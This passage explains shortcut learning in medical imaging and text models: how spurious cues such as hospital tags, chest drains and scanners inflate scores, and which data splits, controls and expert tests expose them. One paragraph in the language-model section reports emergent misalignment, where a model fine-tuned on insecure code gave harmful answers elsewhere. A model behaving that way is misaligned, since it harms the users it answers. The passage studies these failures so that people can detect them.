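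Small datasets also produce chance correlations. In 100 images, a feature unrelated to the disease will typically have a correlation with the label of about 0.1, positive or negative, and in 10,000 images about 0.01. Among 768 unrelated features, the strongest correlation in 100 images would be around 0.3. An ordinary test set exposes these chance correlations, but not a cue that comes from how the clinic gathered its images, for instance if it started using a new camera just before the healthy volunteers came in. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, point out that the validation set then contains the same cue, with very few cases that lack it, which makes it hard to choose the better of two models.

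Retraining the last layer can also repair a model. One method that Delzer and Bender tested does this with a small dataset balanced so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Someone must first know what the cue is and label the examples for it.

Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change the features themselves. The most common method, LoRA, replaces a pretrained weight matrix W with W + BA, where W stays fixed and B and A are narrow matrices that are trained. For a 768 by 768 matrix and an inner width of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 weights instead of 589,824. Adding BA can strengthen or weaken a scanner signal before it reaches the last layer. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so it has more freedom to remove a cue or to build a detector for one that the pretrained features barely represented.

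The evidence does not support a general rule that training fewer weights is safer. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking of adaptation methods. In one study it describes, retraining part of RETFound, a model pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, gave a lower AUROC than training a classifier on its fixed features: 0.869 versus 0.933 on the original dataset, and 0.595 versus 0.799 on an outside one. The larger gap on the outside dataset could be due to a shortcut or to damage to useful pretrained features.

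However, Sourget and colleagues cite a comparison on pneumonia in which training only the last layer produced more bias between patient groups than LoRA did. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that, on six text classification tasks, LoRA came close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning but changed the weights in directions almost unrelated to the pretrained ones. Those experiments did not measure shortcuts, but they are a reason not to assume that models with equal scores have learned the same rules.

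### What the pretrained features contain

Tissue slides look different depending on the laboratory's stains and scanner. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) measured how strongly this affects the features of pathology models. For each image, the researchers found the 50 images with the most similar features and compared how strongly those neighbours reflected cancer type versus medical centre. Cancer type dominated in only one model, Virchow2. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy from the features of nine of the ten models, and the models' mistakes about cancer were linked to similar-looking images from the same centre. A later study of 20 models found none that was fully robust, though models pretrained on more data tended to do better.

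Fine-tuning can reduce the problem if it is designed to. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes training ten pathology models to be less sensitive to such differences, and Phuntsho and colleagues report that the average robustness score rose from about 0.72 to 0.87. In another study they review, researchers suppressed the hospital signal in a pathology model called UNI. The AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. An ordinary no-code platform trains for accuracy on the user's labels, and that objective does not reward giving up some accuracy to suppress the hospital signal.

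Chest X-ray models also carry information about the patient's sex and race. Sourget and colleagues trained small neural networks on the features of their six models, and these networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80. When they plotted the same features in two dimensions and coloured the points by sex or race, they saw no clear pattern. A domain expert who looked only at such a plot could wrongly conclude that the information was absent.

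Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, collected more than 20 ways of checking features into one Python package. The user supplies the feature vectors E, the diagnoses Y and a recorded attribute A, such as sex. The package then looks for signs that

I(E; A | Y) > 0,

which means that the features still carry information about sex among patients with the same diagnosis. One method trains a classifier to predict the attribute, another looks for clusters with unequal error rates, and others compare the groups statistically. Each gives a yes or no, and the package counts the yeses.

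The number of methods that flag a shortcut can be misleading. Cajas and colleagues benchmarked 13 of the methods, and three raised an alarm every time on random data with no signal. On artificial data, where 12 methods applied, requiring at least seven to agree removed the false alarms but missed weak signals. On CheXpert, a public chest X-ray collection, between six and eight of the 13 methods flagged sex in each of seven models, and six or seven flagged race. On a second collection, MIMIC-CXR, only five flagged race.

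Without the three unreliable methods, the MIMIC-CXR result for race drops to two methods out of ten. For RAD-DINO, one of those two had also flagged pure noise in vectors of 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's vectors are longer. Sourget and colleagues' direct prediction of race is therefore stronger evidence that these features can contain information about race.

A positive result from ShortKit-ML suggests that an attribute is present in the features. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that a diagnostic classifier uses the attribute or that any patient is worse off. A negative result covers only the attributes that the user has recorded, so someone would have to label drains before the user could check for them. The user also needs the feature vectors, which a no-code platform may not provide.

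### From encoding a cue to using it

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tried to find out whether disease classifiers use age and sex. Sharma removed the directions in the features that correspond to age and sex, retrained the classifier and measured how much its AUROC fell. Across 12 combinations of model and disease, it fell by between 0.008 and 0.090.

A loss could mean that the classifier treats older-looking eyes as having glaucoma, or that glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc in similar ways, so that removing signs of one also removes some signs of the other. To distinguish these explanations, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, then repeated the test on the pairs. Age and sex no longer predict disease in such a group, so a loss should remain only if the biological overlap is real. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005,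 the smallest that the test can reliably detect. The PAPILA dataset was too small to match on sex as well as age.

The amount of information about age in the features did not predict how much a classifier depended on it. On PAPILA, features from DINOv2, a model pretrained on ordinary photographs, contained less information about age than features from RETFound. But when Sharma removed that information, the glaucoma classifier built on DINOv2's features lost more performance than the one built on RETFound's.

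Whether age counts as a spurious cue is partly a medical judgement, since glaucoma is more common in older people. But in PAPILA the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients, and a classifier that learned this difference would raise false alarms about healthy older people. An ophthalmologist reviewed 20 healthy eyes from PAPILA without knowing their ages or scores. The ten with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people 15 years older on average than the ten with the lowest. The two groups had similar cup-to-disc ratios, which doctors use to look for glaucoma. With only ten eyes in each group, the review could have missed a modest difference in these ratios, but a clinic could repeat this check on its own model using only images, ages and scores.

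Sharma then fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks, three times on each of two datasets. PAPILA has 420 eyes and a large age gap between sick and healthy people. ODIR-5K has 6,713 eyes and a much weaker link between age and glaucoma.

| Dataset and model | AUROC | Correlation between score and age in eyes without glaucoma | AUROC lost when sick and healthy people are the same age |
|---|---|---|---|
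| PAPILA, fixed features | 0.826 | 0.26 | 0.042 |
| PAPILA, fine-tuned | 0.827–0.837 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.097–0.111 |
| ODIR-5K, fixed features | 0.827 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| ODIR-5K, fine-tuned | 0.910–0.912 | about 0.15 | 0.011 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning barely changed the test scores but made the model much more dependent on age, so a doctor who compared only the scores would have missed the change. On ODIR-5K, the improvement remained among people of the same age. The datasets differ in both size and age gap, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the different results.

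A network can also keep detecting a cue that has no measurable effect on its answers. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined a network pretrained on everyday photographs. It has 144 attention heads, components that determine which parts of an image the network combines. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head concentrated on the corner where hospitals print text. It still did so in 122 after the researchers fine-tuned the last two layers, and in 121 after they fine-tuned all the layers.

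Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the same head in a classifier that somebody else had fine-tuned on chest X-rays. Predictions changed for 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads also showed no difference between the two groups. The researchers conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the results are equally consistent with a classifier that makes little use of the text.

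### Associations that nobody listed

ShortKit-ML can only check a cue that the user already suspects. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, developed a way to look for unexpected associations in models that match images with text. One program writes a caption for every image in a collection, and another extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. The model under examination then ranks the images by how well they match a query, such as "person". For each description, the method calculates

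share of top-ranked images with it − share of all images with it.

In one model, smiling was 12 percentage points more common among the top-ranked faces for "person" than in the whole collection. The researchers checked 15 such associations on a second collection of faces, and 14 went in the same direction.

The captions can contain some errors. If the captioning program mentions a smile for a share α of the smiling faces and a share β of the others, the measured difference in smiling between the top-ranked images and the rest is (α − β) times the true difference, so it has the right sign as long as α is larger than β. This assumes that the program has the same error rates on both groups, which may not hold if it was trained on data similar to that of the model being checked.

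Doctors can judge a list of words much more easily than a list of feature vectors. But Parent and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs, and a medical version would need captions that mention the relevant cues. A caption might mention a chest drain but is unlikely to mention a slight difference in sharpness. The method also measures only how often things appear together, so a person still has to decide whether an association is harmful.

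### Shortcuts in fine-tuned language models

Text classifiers can learn shortcuts from individual words. In one standard task, a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. It may learn that this is usually true when the two sentences use the same words, and then wrongly judge that "the patient paid the doctor" follows from "the doctor paid the patient." Cajas and colleagues list this task among the classic sources of shortcuts because the people who write the examples leave patterns in them.

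Report templates create a similar problem. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model to find radiology reports that describe pneumonia, and the clinic that sees most of the pneumonia cases ends every report with the same sentence. The model could learn to rely on that sentence and do well until the clinic changes its template. An expert is more likely to catch this shortcut than one based on scanner noise, because the sentence is readable and the expert might notice it when sorting the reports by label. Phuntsho and colleagues warn that models trained on images and reports together can pick up reporting style in the same way.

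In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on artificial tasks in mathematics, following instructions and answering questions about documents. Either 10% or 90% of the data contained a spurious pattern. The models often, but not always, performed worse at 90%, and none of the three training methods they compared was best in every case.

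Fine-tuning on narrow data can also change how a language model behaves outside the task, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known demonstration, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) connects the effect to spurious correlations and includes experiments on medical text designed to produce it. A test set drawn from the task cannot detect such a change because it contains no questions about anything else. The risk is greatest for a model that writes free text, such as an assistant that answers patients, since a classifier limited to a fixed list of labels has few ways to show such a change.

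## Which held-out tests reveal a shortcut?

A held-out test reveals a shortcut only if the spurious cue predicts the label less well in the test data than it did in training. A test set drawn at random from the uploaded images does not meet this condition. Experts can do better by choosing which cases to hold out and by calculating the score separately for each source of images. They can do this without knowing how neural networks work, but both methods require records that many datasets lack.

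### A model that reads only the hospital's tag

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images, and 40% of the patients at A and 5% of those at B have the disease. A model that reads only the hospital's tag in the corner would give every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one.

The AUROC compares every sick patient with every healthy one. A pair counts for one point if the sick patient has the higher score and half a point if the scores are equal. The 450 sick patients and 1,550 healthy ones make 697,500 pairs.

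| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Higher score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 400 × 950 = 380,000 | Sick patient | 380,000 |
| A | A | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | Tie | 120,000 |
| B | B | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | Tie | 23,750 |
| B | A | 50 × 600 = 30,000 | Healthy patient | 0 |

The total is 523,750 points out of 697,500, an AUROC of 0.75. Within each hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. Adding more images from the same two hospitals in the same proportions would not change either AUROC.

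Real models usually mix a shortcut with some real skill. Suppose another model separates sick from healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.70 within each hospital, but also ranks every patient from A above every patient from B. It gets 380,000 points from the first row and 70% of the 287,500 pairs that were ties before. Its pooled AUROC is 0.83, and a doctor who saw only that number would think the model is much better than it is.

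An expert can calculate how well the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis before training anything. With two hospitals, the AUROC of the hospital tag is the average of the share of sick patients who came from A (400 of 450) and the share of healthy patients who came from B (950 of 1,550), which is about 0.75. The same calculation works for two scanners, wards or years. A result well above 0.50 means that the tag would help a model predict the diagnosis, but not that the model has learned to use it. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 by ranking patients from two hospitals in this way, but they added the calculation only after outside reviewers had seen their analysis.

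To score each hospital separately, a user needs a list of the test images that gives each image's hospital, label and model score. Some platforms don't calculate the results for the user. The Leicester team, for example, got only confidence scores from its three platforms and used a custom script to evaluate the models.

### Five ways to divide the data

The table compares the usual ways of choosing a test set. The last three work properly only if the expert also keeps all of each patient's data on one side of the split, since a patient may return a year later or visit two departments.

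| Split | What it can expose | What it misses | What the expert needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By image | Overfitting to single images | Recognition of patients, and any cue found throughout the dataset | Images and labels |
| By patient | Recognition of patients from the training set | Cues from the scanner, ward or hospital | A patient identifier for each image |
| By time | Cues that changed, for instance with a new scanner or protocol | Cues that stayed the same | Dates, and enough sick patients in the later period |
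| By device | Cues in one scanner's images | Cues that appear on every scanner, such as drains | The scanner used for each image, with sick and healthy patients on each |
| By site | Cues from one hospital's equipment, patients or habits | Cues that hospitals share | Images and comparable labels from several hospitals |

Splitting by image is common, but it is the weakest choice. A well-known malaria collection contains 27,558 images of blood cells from the slides of only about 200 patients. According to *MalariaNet* (2026), researchers usually split it by cell, which puts cells from the same slide in both the training and test sets. Splitting by slide is easy because every filename includes the slide's identifier, but the first version of the *MalariaNet* study also split by cell.

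Many studies do not report how they split their data. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026), a review of dental research, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed a split by patient. Most of the studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), another review, did not explicitly report a split by patient.

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) describes a lung CT study of 110 patients in which accuracy was 81.3% to 83.1% when the researchers split the scans by patient, and higher when they split them by slice. Neighbouring slices show the same anatomy, so splitting by slice can put nearly identical images in the training and test sets.

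Splitting the data by patient prevents this leakage but does not reveal most shortcuts. In the two-hospital example, the tag-reading model would still have an AUROC of 0.75 because the new patients would wear the same tags.

Testing a model on later data than it was trained on can reveal a shortcut only if the data changed over time. According to Healthcare in Europe, researchers at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center found that a network could learn to predict the year a knee X-ray was taken. If a clinic's patients became sicker over the years, its model could use the year as a cue. Testing on the latest year might expose this, but it would not reveal a trace that the clinic's only scanner leaves in every picture.

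A large hospital can sometimes split its data by device without outside help. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar the lungs, on diagnostic CT scans from Toronto hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.95 on held-out scans of the same kind, but 0.66 on scans that a radiotherapy department in the same hospital network had made with other scanners and settings to plan cancer treatment.

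No split of the existing data can reveal a shortcut if the cue and the label coincide completely. If every sick patient went through one scanner and every healthy patient through another, holding out a scanner would leave a test set of only sick or only healthy patients, so the expert would need new images.

### Leaving out a hospital

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured how much a split by site improves on a random one. They had 103,438 recordings of the heart's electrical activity from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set aside each source in turn to represent a new hospital, and tried to predict a model's performance there from the other four. Both methods they compared divided the four sources' recordings into four parts and tested on each part after training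 on the other three. One method divided the recordings at random, and the other divided them by source.

The random method overestimated the AUROC at the new hospital by an average of 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the type of model. Leaving out a whole source gave estimates that were, on average, between 0.03 too low and less than 0.01 too high.

However, large errors in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. For one of the two neural networks, the typical error (root mean square) fell only from 0.159 to 0.137. A split by site therefore gives a fair estimate of how a model will perform at new hospitals on average, but the estimate can be far off for any particular hospital.

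With only two hospitals, leaving one out can't show whether a model trained on both relies on the hospital tag. Every image from hospital A has the same tag, so the tag can't help a model trained only on those images predict the diagnosis. That model's score at hospital B indicates how well it works at another hospital. In Zech and colleagues' study, the model trained on NIH images scored 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.717 at the NIH. Neither score would have exposed the fault in the model trained on both. To find it, they needed separate scores for each hospital or a test at a third hospital.

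Leinonen and colleagues also trained a network to predict which source a recording came from. About 42% of the recordings came from the largest source, so always guessing that source would be right about 42% of the time. A clearly better result would mean that the sources differ in ways a network can detect. A domain expert could run the same test on images with a no-code platform by labelling each image with its hospital instead of its diagnosis. As with the tag calculation, a high score would only be a reason for suspicion.

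### Two eye models tested in 2026

In *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs*, Bachir, Bachir and colleagues (2026) used Google's Vertex AI to train a model on 9,540 photographs from a public collection, half of them labeled as needing referral to a specialist for glaucoma. On 954 held-out photographs, the model's average precision was 0.974, and it detected 91% of the glaucoma cases at the default threshold.

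The team split the photographs individually into training and test sets, without grouping them by patient or eye. Photographs of the same person could therefore be in both sets, and the published results do not show whether this happened or how much it raised the score.

Shenoy and colleagues, the Leicester team, chose their three platforms because each lets the user decide which images go into the test set, so they could split the images by patient. One of the platforms was Vertex AI, which the glaucoma team also used, so the software did not prevent that team from doing the same. The glaucoma team supplied its own list assigning photographs to each set, and could have grouped the list by patient if it had patient identifiers.

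The two teams' tasks and measures differ too much to tell whether the stricter split lowered the Leicester scores. That split could not have exposed a shortcut like the hypothetical depth-imaging one, and neither team tested its model at another hospital.

### Even and odd tumours

A negative control is a task with no real signal, on which a sound procedure should score at chance. The best example from a no-code platform comes from *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images* (Jungo and Hewer, 2023), a study from the Institute of Pathology at the University of Bern. Jungo and Hewer tested Google AutoML and Microsoft Custom Vision on snapshots of stained brain tissue, taking up to 14 from each case.

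The platforms reported good results on real diagnostic tasks. Google reported precision and recall of 98.4%, and Microsoft 96.9%, for telling gliomas (tumours that arise in the brain) from cancers that had spread there. Precision and recall were equal at the platforms' standard setting. The figures were 88.6% and 83.5% for predicting a genetic change that separates two kinds of glioma, a task that is hard even for experienced specialists.

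Jungo and Hewer then gave the platforms a meaningless task. They divided 500 images of a single kind of tumour by whether the laboratory's serial number for the case (its accession number) was even or odd. The images came from 26 even-numbered cases and 25 odd-numbered ones. Google's platform reported 80.8% and Microsoft's reported 78%.

When the pathologists tested the same models on cases not used in training, the apparent skill disappeared. Google's model correctly labelled 82% of the odd images but only 34% of the even ones, an average of 58%. Microsoft's correctly labelled 88% of the odd images and 6% of the even ones, an average of 47%. Both models mostly answered "odd", and Jungo and Hewer judged the results to be no better than chance. The average certainty given with the answers was still 76.3% for Google's model and 72% for Microsoft's.

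The platforms had calculated their own scores on images from the same cases they had trained on. A model that recognised the look of a case, perhaps from its staining, could apply the even or odd label it had learned for that case to the other images. This shortcut would not work on a new case, because the model had not learned a label for it.

A second control supports this explanation. The pathologists took 67 cases and split each case's images evenly between the two classes, so recognising a case no longer helped. The platforms reported scores of 45.3% and 45.5%. The inflated scores in the first control therefore came from differences between cases, not from a general tendency of the software to report high scores.

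The slightly low figures may be due to chance, but memorising cases could also produce them. Each case had five images per class on average. If the platform held out one from the first class, the training set would contain four images of that case in the first class and five in the second. A model that recognised the case would tend to predict the second class, which would be wrong.

For a third control, Jungo and Hewer used 100 images as one class and the same 100, turned upside down, as the other. Tissue on a slide has no natural top or bottom, so a model could succeed only by finding a pattern fixed to the frame, such as a corner that was always slightly brighter. Microsoft's platform reported 57.5%. If it tested on a fifth of the 200 images, that would be 23 out of 40, which could easily be luck. Google's platform rejected the task because it detected rotated copies. This check helps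 guard against duplicates, but it had not stopped different images of one case from ending up in both the training and test sets.

The pathologists also repeated a real task properly, holding out whole cases (18 gliomas and 10 metastases). The models classified between 95% and 98% of the images in each class correctly, close to what the platforms had reported. The reported score was therefore accurate for this task but worthless for the other, and the pathologists could not have told which was which from the platforms' figures alone. Small datasets also seemed to inflate the scores, which often fell when the pathologists added more images.

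### Lung, liver and empty space

Jungo and Hewer also found an actual shortcut. With a few training images, a model seemed to distinguish healthy lung from healthy liver accurately. But when they gave it an image of a small piece of liver on an empty background, it classified it as lung. Lung tissue is full of air spaces and liver is solid, so the model may just have measured how much of the picture the tissue covered.

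They added a few images of small pieces of liver next to empty space to the training set, and the model stopped making that mistake. They reported no figures for this experiment and did not test whether the model had switched to another shortcut. Still, this is the closest example so far of domain experts catching a shortcut in a model they had trained themselves. They did it without code, using one unusual image and their knowledge of what lung looks like under a microscope.

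None of their negative controls would have caught this shortcut. The label in such a control, whether an accession number is even, is unrelated to the amount of tissue in the image, the scanner, the ward or the urgency of the case. The control tests the procedure for leakage, but a model can pass it and still learn a shortcut on the real task, where the label is correlated with these factors.

A more revealing control uses a medically absurd label that may still be linked to who the patients were and where they were scanned. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from a large arthritis study to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health reports that the networks were surprisingly accurate, although nothing in a knee reveals either habit. This may be because people in different places eat differently and are X-rayed on different machines.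 That link would remain if the data were split by patient, unlike the one for even and odd tumours.

A clinic could use this idea by training a model to tell weekday scans from weekend ones. If the model succeeded on new patients, that would suggest the images contain traces of how the clinic works, which a diagnostic model could also pick up. But weekend patients may also be sicker, so the model could be detecting signs of illness instead.

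### What a test at another hospital cannot settle

Jungo and Hewer call their test on new cases "external validation", but the cases came from their own laboratory and scanner. A test on another hospital's data is more demanding, but a model that relies on a shortcut can still pass it.

The new hospital's images may contain the same cue. Suppose a model has learned to recognise portable X-ray machines, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to leave their beds. If the new hospital takes 1,000 portable images and 1,000 ordinary ones, and 40% of the portable images and 5% of the ordinary ones come from patients with the disease, the arithmetic is the same as for the hospital tags and the AUROC is again 0.75. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues warn that an external test alone may not detect a badly behaved model.

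The new data may also overlap with the training data. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* points out that public collections sometimes share images or patients, so a model trained on one has already been trained on part of the other. When a doctor fine-tunes a foundation model, the public test set may also have been part of the pretraining data.

Some hospitals' data are easier to classify, and easy cases can make up for the performance a model loses when its shortcut stops working. Several of Leinonen and colleagues' models did better on recordings from Shandong Provincial Hospital, about 60% of which were normal, than tests on the models' own training data had predicted. Ong Ly and colleagues found that models did consistently well on the NIH's chest X-rays, possibly because the cases there were less complex.

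Small external datasets can also make a test inconclusive. Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai's own data and 0.756 on data from Indiana, which included few cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the Indiana score ran from 0.674 to 0.838, so the test could not show whether performance had dropped substantially or not at all.

If the score does fall, the expert still has to find out why. The Toronto lung model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.66 when the scanners changed, but the patients also changed, from people having a diagnostic scan to people about to receive radiotherapy for lung cancer. Labels can differ too. The Shandong hospital used another coding system for its heart recordings, and Leinonen and colleagues had to use a statistical prediction to fill in one of the labels for its abnormal recordings. A shortcut, a harder group of patients and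 inconsistent labels can all produce the same drop. To tell these causes apart, the expert has to run experiments on the suspected cue itself.

### Estimating the drop without another hospital

Most clinics have no second hospital to test on. Ong Ly and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the result from local data alone. They trained a second model on the same images after shuffling the pixels of each one at random. A shuffled X-ray still has the same number of dark and bright pixels, but no ribs, heart or lungs, and no radiologist could read it. If a model can still predict the diagnosis, it must be using the overall mix of brightness, which depends heavily on the scanner and its settings. The estimate is

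expected external AUROC = normal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5.

For the Toronto lung scans, the model trained on shuffled images had an AUROC of 0.85. The formula gives 0.95 − 0.85 + 0.5 = 0.60, which is much closer than the original 0.95 to the true result of 0.66 in the radiotherapy department.

The team tried the method on X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and hospital discharge notes. For the notes, they shuffled the words and the letters. The method's estimate was closer to the truth than the ordinary test score in eight of 11 pairs of training and external data. On average, the ordinary score was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low.

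Individual estimates can be badly wrong. For one collection of heart recordings, the formula predicted 0.52 and the model scored 0.70. For models trained on CheXpert, the ordinary score was a better predictor than the formula. The formula assumes that the normal model depends on the brightness cue as much as the shuffled model does, which is false if the disease is easy to see. It also treats anything left after shuffling as spurious. Obesity raises the risk of an enlarged heart and may change the overall brightness of an X-ray, so the method could count a real risk factor as spurious. Ong Ly and colleagues checked this by testing the shuffled models on shuffled images from other sources. The average AUROC was 0.52, so very little of what those models had learned was useful outside the original data.

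The method misses any cue that depends on shape or position and doesn't change the image's distribution of brightness. For example, it would miss a hospital tag in a different typeface with the same number of white pixels. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that people who know the task could hide the medical evidence in other ways, such as by covering the lungs before training a pneumonia model. A radiologist is well placed to decide what to cover, but someone still has to produce the altered images.

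They also found that adding a second hospital's data does not reliably fix the problem. A model trained on the MIMIC-CXR collection scored 0.73 on CheXpert, but 0.69 after they added the NIH's X-rays to the training data. The combined data gave the model more to learn from, but also a new difference between hospitals that it could use as a shortcut.

### What the guidelines ask for

Two guidelines cover studies of medical prediction models, whether or not the developers wrote code. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a published study should report, several of which would help a reader look for shortcuts. These include where and when the researchers collected the data, how many centres took part, how they divided the data, and how the test data differ from the training data. Researchers should also report scores for important subgroups, though the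 examples given are social and demographic groups, not patients with a drain or from a particular scanner.

TRIPOD+AI covers what researchers disclose, and its developers state that it is not a tool for judging quality. The glaucoma study's team took TRIPOD+AI into account and reported that they had split the data by image and done no external testing. This disclosure lets a careful reader find the weakness but does not remove it from the model.

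*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the companion tool for judging quality, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. One question is whether they avoided relying only on performance on the training data, and another is whether there is evidence that they prevented leakage when they split the data. A study that had several images per patient and split them by image would do badly on the second question.

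The PROBAST+AI questions most relevant to shortcuts are about whether researchers measured the model's inputs in the same way for every participant, and without knowing the outcome. These questions don't mention machine learning, so a clinician in Leicester could have used them to object to the depth-imaging setting without understanding how the model worked. None of the 34 questions is about whether researchers ran a negative control or tested a particular cue.

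These tools work only when studies report enough detail to be judged. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026), a review of models that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older version of PROBAST as its main tool. The reviewers explained that many studies did not report details such as safeguards against leakage, so a full assessment with the new version would mostly have measured missing information rather than demonstrated bias.

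## Which experiments can an expert run to test a suspected cue?

An expert can test a suspected cue by comparing cases with and without it, adding it to images that lack it, or covering the part of the image that ought to matter. These tests help show whether a spurious cue explains a lower score at another hospital, which the score alone cannot show. The expert can run all three without code if the platform gives a prediction for each image, although covering part of the image usually means training a second model. The expert can also use an image generator to see what would change the model's prediction. This can reveal cues that nobody suspected, but a specialist has to build the generator.

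| Test | What the expert needs | Result that suggests a shortcut | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare cases with and without the cue | A note of whether each test image has the cue | The model misses sick patients who lack the cue, or raises false alarms about healthy ones who have it | Cases without the cue may be harder to diagnose |
| Add the cue | Clean images and an image editor, or a second photograph | Many predictions switch to the diagnosis that usually goes with the cue | The model may react to the editing |
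| Cover the region that should matter | Masked copies of the images | The model still predicts the diagnosis | The shape of the mask, or real evidence outside it, may give the answer away |
| View generated image pairs | A generator built for the model | The paired images differ in something medically irrelevant | Viewers may overlook or misread the change |

### Comparing patients with and without a drain

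Suppose a test set contains 200 patients with a pneumothorax, 160 of whom have a chest drain, and 800 patients without a pneumothorax, 40 of whom have a drain for another reason. A model that follows the rule "drain means pneumothorax" would give these results:

| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 160 patients, all correct | 40 patients, all missed |
| No pneumothorax | 40 patients, all false alarms | 760 patients, all correct |

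The model classifies 920 of the 1,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of 92%. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, is 80%, but it detects none of the 40 with an untreated pneumothorax.

To run this test, the expert records whether each test image shows a drain, preferably without seeing the model's answers. The expert then counts the right and wrong answers in each of the four groups, which requires only a spreadsheet.

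Labelling a cue can take less expertise than diagnosing the disease. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) had two data science students label chest drains in X-rays from the CheXpert collection. The students had never worked with medical images and learned what drains look like from published guides. They labelled the X-rays independently, discussed any disagreements and dropped the images they could not agree on.

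The researchers then tested their models on 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The AUROC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax patients had drains and 0.77 when none did. On X-rays from the NIH, the same models scored 0.81 and 0.66. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised both CheXpert scores but narrowed the gap between them only from 0.10 to 0.08.

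For larger collections, researchers often train a second model to find the drains. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, a coding agent built a drain detector that took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card. The detector found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. The detector in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUROC of only 0.84 on 60 test images. The researchers therefore kept only the X-rays with very high or very low drain scores, which reduces errors but may leave out X-rays with faint or partly hidden drains.

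Errors in these labels can hide a shortcut. If software overlooked 10% of the drains in the example, 16 treated pneumothorax patients would be put in the drain-free group. The drain-reading model would detect those 16 of the group's 56 pneumothorax patients, so its sensitivity there would appear to be 29% instead of zero. An expert could prevent this by rechecking the pneumothorax images labelled drain-free, since there are only a few dozen here.

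AUROCs need more care because they depend on which patients the expert compares. If the expert compares each group of pneumothorax patients with all 800 patients without pneumothorax, the drain-reading model's AUROC is 0.975 for those with drains and 0.475 for those without. If the expert instead compares patients with and without pneumothorax only when they have the same drain status, every pair is a tie, so both groups have an AUROC of 0.50 and there is no gap between them. The sign of a shortcut is then that both AUROCs are far below the overall AUROC of 0.875.

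Pedersen and colleagues used the second kind of comparison for MedCLIP. Neither group's score was far below the overall AUROC of 0.839. However, according to the labels, 63% of the pneumothorax patients and 46% of the others had a drain. Because this difference is so small, a model could gain little from using drains on this test set, and a model that did use them would have been hard to detect with this test.

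### How many cases are enough

The most informative cases are pneumothorax patients without a drain, and a clinic may have few of them. To measure a sensitivity p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an expert needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

cases. For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 62 drain-free pneumothorax patients. If only one pneumothorax patient in five has no drain, as in the example, the clinic would have to collect about 310 pneumothorax cases to get them. The 40 in the example would give a margin of about 12 points.

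Ten cases can be enough to reveal a gross failure. A model with 80% sensitivity would detect the condition in three or fewer of ten patients who have it less than 0.1% of the time, so a doctor who sees that result can be confident that the model's sensitivity on such patients is below 80%. A good result on ten patients is weaker evidence, because a model with 60% sensitivity would detect eight or more of them about 17% of the time. Published subgroup scores can be based on even fewer cases. Pedersen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.852 for pneumothorax on one brand of scanner, but only four of the patients scanned on it had the condition.

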